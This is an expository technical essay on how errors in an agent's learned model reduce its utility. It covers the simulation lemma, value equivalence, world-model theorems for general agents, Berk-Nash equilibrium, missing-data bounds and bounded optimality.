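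Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof. Take any policy, and let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between its value in the model and its value in the environment. The immediate reward contributes at most e_R to this difference. The misplaced probability, e_P/2, can at worst replace the best possible future with the worst, a difference of 1/(1 − γ), so after one step of discounting it contributes at most γe_P/(2(1 − γ)). Finally, the model may misjudge the value of the next state itself by up to D, which contributes at most γD. Together,

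D ≤ e_R + γe_P / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γe_P / (2(1 − γ)²)

With e_P = 0.02 and no reward error, the bound is 0.9 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 99 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, which makes reward errors less serious by comparison. A reward error of 0.02 with perfect transitions would change the value by at most 0.2 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

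The lemma compares one policy's utility in two environments, but an agent that plans with a learned model may also choose the wrong policy. The agent can undervalue the best policy by up to D and overvalue another by up to D, so the policy it chooses can be worse than the best by up to 2D. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 198, which exceeds the maximum utility of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons. In the example, its proof in effect lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, which adds up to 200 per cent after 200 steps. In fact, at least 99 per cent of the remaining overlap between the predicted and true probabilities survives each step, so about 13 per cent is left after 200. Using this, they derived a lower limit:

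D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

For e_P = 0.02 and no reward error, it gives 0.83 out of 10 and 49.7 out of 100.

Lobel and Parr also proved, with an example like the following, that no general limit can be lower. A machine yields a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the agent's model gives it a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 100, but only 50.3 under the model. If the agent could instead have a steady reward of 0.6 a step, worth 60, it would choose that and lose 40. The opposite error also reduces utility. If the machine does have this chance of breaking down and the model omits it, the agent chooses the machine, expecting 100, and gets 50.3 instead of 60.

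### Why actual losses are often smaller

The lemma covers the case where every state has the largest error and all the errors push the value in the same direction. In practice, errors partly cancel out, and many are in states the agent rarely visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the transition error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the model. An error that affects 5 per cent of those steps then counts a twentieth as much as the same error at every step.

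The effects of an error may also fade. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic environments in which a small change in the state has a limited effect on what follows. Suppose a model's prediction of a robot arm's movement is off by 0.01 units at each step, and each 0.01 units of displacement changes the reward by at most 0.01. If the arm's controller halves any displacement at each step, the predicted and actual positions never differ by more than 0.02 units, and the value is wrong by at most about 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. If displacements persist instead, the bound on the value error is 99 out of 100, as in the original lemma.

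Even a large error in predicted values is harmless if the agent still ranks the best policy first. It will do so if that policy's value exceeds every other policy's by more than 2D. An agent that keeps learning can also use new data to correct some, but not all, kinds of error. The player who estimated 0.6 will see two heads in about 64 per cent of tosses instead of the expected 36 per cent, and should revise the estimate.

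Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress requires changing the model's training objective, because sharper analysis of the same errors will not help.

### Over-optimistic planning

A planner takes the option with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose options whose value the model overestimates. Suppose three machines each pay 0.5 on average, and the agent's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three is 0.6 unless all three are 0.4, which has a probability of 1/8. On average, the agent therefore expects 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.575 but gets 0.5.

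This optimism can also lead to worse choices. If the agent knows that a fourth machine pays exactly 0.55, it will still choose one of the other three in seven cases out of eight, and lose 0.05 each time. Adding uncertain machines makes this mistake more common, because the chance that at least one looks better than it is rises from 87.5 per cent with three machines to 99.9 per cent with ten.

The same thing happens with long plans. The agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, so that value is at least as high as the one predicted for the truly best policy. If the prediction for the best policy is right on average, the predicted value of the chosen policy is, on average, at least the best policy's true value. The chosen policy can't actually earn more than that, and it earns less whenever it isn't the best. So the agent will earn less than it predicted, on average, unless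 it always finds a best policy and predicts its value correctly.

One remedy is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases where it makes the same prediction, each outcome occurs as often as predicted. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that an agent making a single decision from a calibrated predictor gets, on average, the utility it expects. The estimates for the three machines are not calibrated, because machines with an estimate of 0.6 pay only 0.5. An agent that took this into account would lower the high estimates and raise the low ones to 0.5, and would then choose the machine that pays 0.55.

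A predictor can be calibrated and still be inaccurate. Suppose half of all games use fair coins, the other half use coins with a heads probability of 0.8, and a label shows which kind each game uses. A player who ignores the label but knows the overall frequencies gives two heads a probability of 0.445, guesses 2 every time, and wins an average of 44.5 cents per game, exactly as predicted. Reading the label would raise that average to 57 cents.

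### Value equivalence

Some errors don't reduce utility, so a model can omit parts of the environment by design. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this idea precisely. Many planning methods calculate a policy's value through repeated Bellman updates. Each update starts from a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted average of that function over the possible next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if every update using a policy and a function from those sets gives the same result under both models.

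Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 5. A model that predicts an even chance of two other states, worth 0 and 10, is wrong about the next state every time. But the average is still 5, so with equal rewards the update is the same as with a correct model. A second value function, perhaps for another goal, might assign 5 to the true next state and 0 to the other two. The correct model would then give an average of 5 and the wrong model an average of 0, so their updates would differ.

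Each added policy or function can rule out more models, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens. With 20 states and 5 actions, a model of the transitions has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. If the model has to give correct updates for every action and for ten independent functions, at most 1,000 of those numbers can still vary, and with 20 independent functions none can.

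Planning does not require correct updates for every possible function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give every policy its correct value. Many different models can meet this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the environment. For instance, if the background of an image has no effect on reward, a model can predict the background incorrectly and still meet the condition.

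DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works in a similar way. Its designers trained it to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search preferred, but gave it no direct target for how one state leads to the next (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Grimm and colleagues (2021) argued that this training reduces an upper limit on the model's value errors, and a modification based on their theory slightly improved MuZero's results on Atari games. But in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's training objective and others like it, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and values, and they proposed corrections. They also found that although a model without randomness can be enough to predict values accurately, learning a calibrated model with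 randomness still has advantages.

A model trained this way is specific to the reward it was trained on. If the agent later receives a reward for something in the background of the image, its model may be useless. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a good model as one that captures the properties relevant to its purpose, but a generalist agent has many purposes.

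An agent that maximizes only one reward needs little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, if all environments are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for any single reward that varies between states contains n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. This is the information needed to pick one action in each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

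### Must a general agent have an accurate model?

An agent that succeeds at many goals has less room for error about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves, even if the agent was never designed to have a model.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent acts deterministically. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

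Suppose an action opens a stuck door with probability 0.3. The questioner gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and have it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. The switch reveals that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but if its failure rate is low it can't be far off. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields a full model, in which the error for a transition with true probability P is at most

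√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability | Failure rate | Longest goal | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 steps | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 steps | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 steps | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 steps | 0.015 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception, because the error in the last row can be larger than the event's probability, and the agent may then behave as if the event never happened. Such events can still matter, since a 1 per cent chance of breakdown halved the value of the machine in the earlier example.

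Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal that depends only on the next state without its policy placing any limit on what the transition probabilities could be.

Another test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

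Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without teaching it a model of its environment. This is a strong reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. But the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan. The title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*, could be read as claiming both.

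*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, but calls this result counterintuitive because it covers even an agent whose observations never change. Such an agent can still choose the better button if it knows the transition probabilities, and then move at random until it reaches the goal. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could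 achieve them perfectly without knowing those probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average failure over the test goals, which is a more realistic condition. The resulting guarantee is weaker because the bound on the model's average error includes a term proportional to the average failure rate, and this term does not shrink as goals get longer. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

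Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned whether real agents could meet the original condition. They proved that if an agent is less than optimal and its action depends only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal long enough that the agent exceeds that rate. For example, suppose an agent is 99 per cent as likely as the best policy to get through a certain step. If a goal required that step 500 times, the agent would have less than 1 per cent of the best policy's chance of success. The original theorem still holds for goals of limited length, but for such agents one cannot make the model as accurate as one likes by lengthening the goals while keeping the failure rate fixed.

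Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of about 100 steps, their limit on the error is 0.037, half that of Richens and colleagues. An agent that shops online might pass the test for the login and checkout steps while having a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. However, the basic version of the test needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent understands a known part of its environment but cannot discover an unknown part.

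## Errors that more data does not correct

An agent that keeps learning corrects many of the errors in its model, but some can last forever. The agent may never take the action that would expose an error, its candidate models may all be wrong, or its data may lack the outcomes it needs to know about. More data of the same kind does not correct these errors, and the agent may keep losing utility because of them.

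### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0.5 and a risky one with a reward of 0.8. The agent knows the safe option's reward but expects only 0.4 from the risky one. If it looks just one step ahead, it takes the safe option every time. It always receives exactly the 0.5 it predicted, so it has no reason to revise its model, even though the risky option would give it 0.3 more per step, or 300 more over 1,000 steps.

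Bayes' rule doesn't correct this error. Suppose the estimate of 0.4 is the average of two equally probable hypotheses, one in which the risky option pays 0.8 and one in which it pays 0. Under both, the safe option always pays 0.5, so taking it leaves their probabilities at one half.

Looking further ahead can help. With two steps left, trying the risky option earns an average of 0.4 on the first step, and taking whichever option proves better earns an average of 0.65 on the second. The total of 1.05 beats the 1.0 from taking the safe option twice. But suppose the risky option is a trap in the bad candidate, so that trying it once means a reward of 0 forever. Trying it then earns an average of 0.4 per step, however far ahead the agent looks, so even a patient agent stays with the safe option. A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on a fixed policy in the same way.

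A general theorem describes what such an agent does learn. Let μ be the true environment and ξ the average of all the agent's candidates, weighted by its prior. Let V(π, μ | h) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π in μ after history h. If the prior gives μ a positive weight and the agent follows π, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

as the history gets longer. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses as its starting point. They proved that the agent's probabilities for everything that will happen under π converge to the true ones. The environment can keep changing, and it can contain other agents that are learning.

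The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent's history contains no results from other policies, so its estimates of their values can stay wrong. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration or optimism to AIXI to reduce this problem. An optimistic agent judges each option by the most favourable candidate it still considers plausible, so it would rate the risky option at 0.8 and try it, but it would also enter the trap.

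### Candidates that are all wrong

Exploration may not help if the model class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true environment. Suppose a player of the Two Coins Game thinks the coins land heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.9, and at first considers both equally likely. The actual probability is 0.7. Both candidates are 0.2 away from the truth, but after 100 coins, 70 of them heads, Bayes' rule favours 0.5 by about 1,260 to 1, because a coin with a heads probability of 0.9 would almost never land tails 30 times. The player therefore settles on guessing 1 and wins 42 cents a round on average, when guessing 2 would win 49.

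The distance that matters here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that measures how easily a gambler can tell two slot machines apart:

K = Σ (true probability) × ln (true probability / candidate's probability)

The sum runs over the possible observations. For one coin, K is 0.082 for the candidate 0.5 and 0.154 for 0.9. After t observations, the odds in favour of the closer candidate grow by a factor of roughly e^(t × difference in K). *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) derives this by taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns a product of probability ratios into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average term of this sum approaches the difference in K. The probability of every candidate except the closest therefore tends to zero, even though the closest one is false.

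The player's guesses do not affect the coins. When an agent's actions do affect its data, the closest candidate depends on what the agent does, and what it does depends on which candidate it believes. Esponda and Pouzo call a strategy a Berk-Nash equilibrium if these two fit together:

- The strategy is optimal given the agent's beliefs.
- The beliefs put all their probability on the candidates closest to the truth, where K is averaged over the actions that the strategy takes.

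With several players, both conditions apply to each of them. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs instead of the second condition. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium and that, if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria.

In their main example, a seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high one 20. The seller believes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller has ruled out.

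| Seller's behaviour | Closest candidate | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 10 | a = 35, b = 3.3, among others | 56.8 | 20 |
| Always charges 2 | a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | a = 40, b = 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller who always charges 10 comes to believe that 2 would be better, and vice versa. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods, on average, and 10 in the other. The seller then expects 66.7 per period and earns exactly that on average, since 35/36 × 68 + 1/36 × 20 ≈ 66.7. Always charging 2 would earn 68. The seller keeps trying both prices, so the loss does not come from a lack of exploration.

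In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will match the first except for chance and the effect of feedback. Students who did badly tend to improve after criticism, and those who did well tend to get worse after praise, because extreme results are rarely repeated.

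Suppose performances are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and insincere feedback reduces the instructor's utility by twice the size of the student's first performance. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises about 81 per cent of students, although only half did worse than average. The instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. Observing more students only confirms these beliefs. An instructor whose model left open how strongly the first performance predicts the second would learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

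A false model does not always reduce utility. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who pay a progressive tax and wrongly think that the marginal rate, the tax on an extra dollar, is the same at every income. Suppose effort x produces income x apart from chance, the tax on income z is z²/4, and effort reduces utility by x²/2. One worker thinks the tax is a fixed percentage of income, so they mistake the average rate for the marginal one and choose an effort of 0.8. The other thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage. This worker learns the correct marginal rate at their own income and chooses 0.67, which is optimal. Apart from the effects of chance, the first worker's utility is 0.320 and the second's is 0.333.

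### Environments that contain other AIXIs

AIXI's model class is very large, but it can also be misspecified. It contains the environments whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. No program can do this for AIXI's own choices. The probabilities in an environment that contains a second AIXI depend on that AIXI's choices, so the environment is not in the class. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply, and two AIXIs may never learn to predict each other.

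Adding the missing environment doesn't solve the problem, because if the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its candidates, its own best policy may change. The second agent then needs a new candidate, which may change its policy in turn. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the "grain of truth problem" as finding a prior that lets agents playing a game give positive probability to each other's true behaviour without knowing it from the start.

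*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response to any such belief is a policy of the same form, so each player's candidates include the other's actual policy. If the players add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, to their candidates, the best response may no longer be among them.

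Leike and colleagues found a large class that avoids this by giving programs access to a "reflective oracle". A program can query the oracle on whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. A program could query which output it is more likely to give and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random, with equal chances, so that the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often. The resulting class contains every computable policy and the policies of Bayesian agents that use the whole class as their candidates.

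A Bayesian agent may explore too little if it expects traps, even when its hypotheses include the true one. But Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an agent that also predicts its own actions. Each hypothesis it considers is a "universe", which describes the agent's behaviour together with everything around it, and simpler universes get more weight. The agent predicts with a "reflective universal inductor", which can consistently handle universes containing agents that use the same inductor. The paper proves that such an inductor exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

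A universe is shorter to describe if its agents run similar programs, so the prior favours such universes. The agent can then treat its own action as evidence about what others will do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, and each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent is certain that the copy will make the same choice, it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

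If the true universe is among their candidates, such agents converge towards a state in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent does not take. The agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

### When the most likely model is true

Hibbard asks when an agent that keeps only its most probable model will end up with the true one. The candidate models are programs with finitely many states. Each program's score is the probability it assigns to the history times 2^(−L), where L is the program's length.

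Even if the true program is a candidate, another may score higher. A shorter program that behaves identically always does. An unusual start can also have a permanent effect. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a light will be green forever or red forever, and the light turns out green. The program "always green" gives this history a probability of 1, while the true program gives it 1/2. The false program is also shorter, so its score stays higher.

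Hibbard proves that a rival program n bits longer than the true program has a higher score with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, however long the history is. For 10 extra bits, the bound is 1 in 1,024. Because the weights of all programs have a finite sum, enlarging a finite set of programs can make the agent's chance of choosing one outside it as small as desired.

More data eliminates a rival program in this set if some statistic of the history, such as how often the agent presses left and then sees red, settles at different values under the rival and the true program. Hibbard shows that such frequencies settle if the program always ends up in the same group of states and can get from any state in that group to any other. The light does not meet this condition, because green and red are separate permanent states. If all the candidates meet it, the selected program may still not be the true one,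 but any rival whose chance of being selected does not approach zero must give every finite sequence the same long-run frequency as the true program.

These results assume that the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random, so it keeps trying every action. An agent that always takes the safe option violates this assumption.

### Missing outcomes

Econometricians use the term "identification problem" for uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Dominitz and Manski study the case in which some outcomes are missing. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and researchers observe them for 70 per cent of a population, with an average of 0.6. If the unknown average of the other 30 per cent is m, then

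overall average = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m = 0.42 + 0.3m

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall average lies between 0.42 and 0.72. The width of this range, 0.3, is the share of outcomes that are missing. If each outcome is 0 or 1, increasing the sample from 1,000 people to a million reduces the standard error of the observed average from about 0.019 to 0.0006, but the range stays 0.3 wide because the same share of outcomes is missing.

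Only an assumption or a different kind of data can narrow the range. Many researchers assume that outcomes are "missing at random", which here means that m, and therefore the overall average, is also 0.6. A weaker assumption, that m is within 0.1 of the observed average, puts the overall average between 0.57 and 0.63. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

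Election polls are an extreme case. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to actions, because nobody can observe how a person would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Suppose 70 per cent of patients received treatment A and averaged 0.6, while 30 per cent received B and averaged 0.5. The average would be between 0.42 and 0.72 if everyone received A, and between 0.15 and 0.85 if everyone received B, so these data don't show which treatment is better. An ideal randomised trial would solve the problem, but in real trials some patients drop out or ignore their assigned treatment. For an option that nobody has tried, the range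 is the full 0 to 1.

### Could AI handle missing data better than people?

Dominitz and Manski see intelligence in decision-making mainly as the ability to specify a realistic set of possible environments. The set should be large enough to avoid unjustified certainty but small enough to reflect credible information. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they argue that AI based on current machine learning will not specify such sets better than people do when data are missing.

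Their evidence is that machine-learning researchers mostly delete incomplete records, reweight the data or fill the gaps with artificial values, and that these methods usually assume that data are missing at random. They found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions to obtain a range. They also argue that recording more facts about each person does not make the assumption credible. For example, if people take a job only when it pays more than some personal minimum, observed wages are too high to represent everyone, and recording more facts about people need not remove the bias.

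The bounds apply to any reasoner, so no AI could narrow them with the same data and no further assumptions. The claim about who will find better assumptions is less secure, because a review of the methods researchers publish doesn't show what the systems they train can do. A language model could calculate these bounds and, much as a human expert would, use studies of people who don't answer surveys to suggest a reasonable limit on m. Dominitz and Manski allow that AI may someday find a better approach, but not on its current path.

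Some later results bear on the question indirectly. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current AI can be good at obtaining missing information when it can act, although the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work fell short of an employee's standard. Neither result tests assumptions about data that nobody can collect. Researchers could test this directly by hiding some known survey answers, asking econometricians and AI systems for a range, and comparing how narrow the ranges are and how often they contain the true value.

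### Equal predictions, unequal utility

Two agents can have the same data, predict it equally well and still differ permanently in utility. Suppose both have taken the safe option 1,000 times because the risky one was unavailable, and both have predicted every reward perfectly. The cautious agent expects a reward of 0.4 from the risky option, and the bold agent expects 0.6. The risky option then becomes available for another 1,000 steps. Both agents look one step ahead, and a single try reveals the risky option's reward.

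| Risky option | Cautious agent's regret | Bold agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.8 | 300 | 0 |
| Pays 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pays 0 and ends all later reward | 0 | 500 |

If there is no trap, the bold agent corrects its mistake after one step, while the cautious agent's mistake lasts. If there is one, the bold agent loses everything. The first 1,000 steps give no reason to prefer either agent, so a measure of how well they predicted their own results would rank them equally.

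The evaluator may lack the same data. The cautious agent's record shows that its policy earns 0.5 per step, but calculating its regret requires the value of an option it never took. If that option's reward could be anywhere from 0 to 1 per step, the agent's regret could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 per step, however long the record is.

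## Limited computation and agents smaller than their environment

Most of the examples so far assume that an agent chooses its action instantly, however much calculation the choice requires. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they may act too late or rely on a rough guess. They are also part of the world they are trying to model. Researchers disagree about how much of this a definition of intelligence should include.

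### Should efficiency count?

In 1995 the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition AIXI is not intelligent, because it has unlimited computing power. Ray Kurzweil similarly defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

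Legg and Hutter quote both definitions and reply that adding resource limits is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every agent already faces them and a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter consider "efficiency of intelligence", or intelligence per unit of computing, an important goal for AI research but not part of the definition.

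Schaul and colleagues object that universal intelligence gives two agents the same score if they would choose the same actions, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI itself would compute forever without acting.

A good answer to the claim that resource limits are superfluous is that Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out the limits real agents face, because its environments wait for each action. A chess program that finds its moves in a second gets the same score as one that takes a thousand years to find the same moves. An evaluator could fix this by letting the environment continue while the agent thinks, and counting each cycle without a decision as "no action". The slow program would then have a different policy and would lose on time. But the evaluator would have to say how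 much computing an agent can do in each cycle, which means specifying a machine.

The rat is not a counterexample to adding a deadline, because a deadline gives no bonus for a small brain. A rat and a human who gave equally good answers in time would score the same. Complexity measures that penalize long running times don't solve the problem by themselves, because they apply to the environment's program, not the agent's.

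### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compare four standards of rationality.

| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always take the action with the highest expected utility | Working out the action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it started calculating | The answer may come far too late |
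| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best combination of calculation and action for each decision | Choosing what to calculate also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on its machine | The best program is usually unknown |

To define bounded optimality, let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E, with a stated probability for each environment. The program l is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all policies, even if no program could carry it out in time. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible on M if some program running on M produces each action at the right moment. This is much stricter than being computable, which requires only that a program produce the action eventually.

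In tournament chess, a program could find a perfect move by searching to the end of the game, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the highest expected score against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal, even though no program on that computer can play with perfect rationality.

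Metalevel rationality goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 proposed maximising expected utility after taking into account the utility lost by deliberating. But deciding which calculations are worth making can be harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality is a criterion for whole programs rather than single decisions. The best program may use a crude rule for when to stop calculating, if a better rule would take too long to apply.

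Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is stable between agents. If two players with unlimited computing repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium. His theorem models the players as finite automata and requires the maximum number of states to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

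### A slower program and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of deadlines with three procedures, here called quick, medium and exact. Each gives its answer only when it finishes, and an agent without an answer at the deadline gets nothing. In the last two columns, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds.

| Procedure | Time needed | Utility of answer | Deadline at 6 seconds | Random deadline | Random deadline, machine twice as fast |
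|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Exact | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The exact procedure is best when there is no deadline. With a random deadline, it finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure finishes in time in half of cases and achieves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

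A program can also run several procedures in turn and use the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. In this example, running quick and then medium only ties with medium alone, but in other cases a sequence does better. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. Letters came at unpredictable times, and the sorter could use neural networks of different sizes, with the larger ones slower but more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

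A designer usually has to learn the procedures and estimate their quality from data. Suppose each learned procedure is within 0.05 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. The program with the highest estimated quality will then fall short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. The estimation error counts twice, as it does when an agent plans with a learned model.

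### Placing the agent inside its environment

Bounded optimality limits the agent's machine but keeps it separate from the environment, so nothing that happens in the world can damage it, upgrade it or switch it off. Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two steps, first by putting the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each time step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. The agent could in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors, which AIXI cannot do. It could also face an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in all such environments.

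In the second step, the environment also carries out the agent's calculations. There is no longer any need to set a time limit, because the agent gets as much computing as the environment provides. The value is

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

Here π_t is the agent's whole state at time t, including its code and memory, and the sum is over all its possible states. The environment produces π_t from the agent's past states with probability ρ, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) shows that the formula amounts to the expected weighted sum of utility over time.

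The formula contains no separate actions or observations. One looks for the best initial program, π_1, whereas in universal intelligence one looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. The environment determines everything that follows π_1. Orseau and Ring limit π_1's length because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit corresponds to the amount of code that programmers are willing to write.

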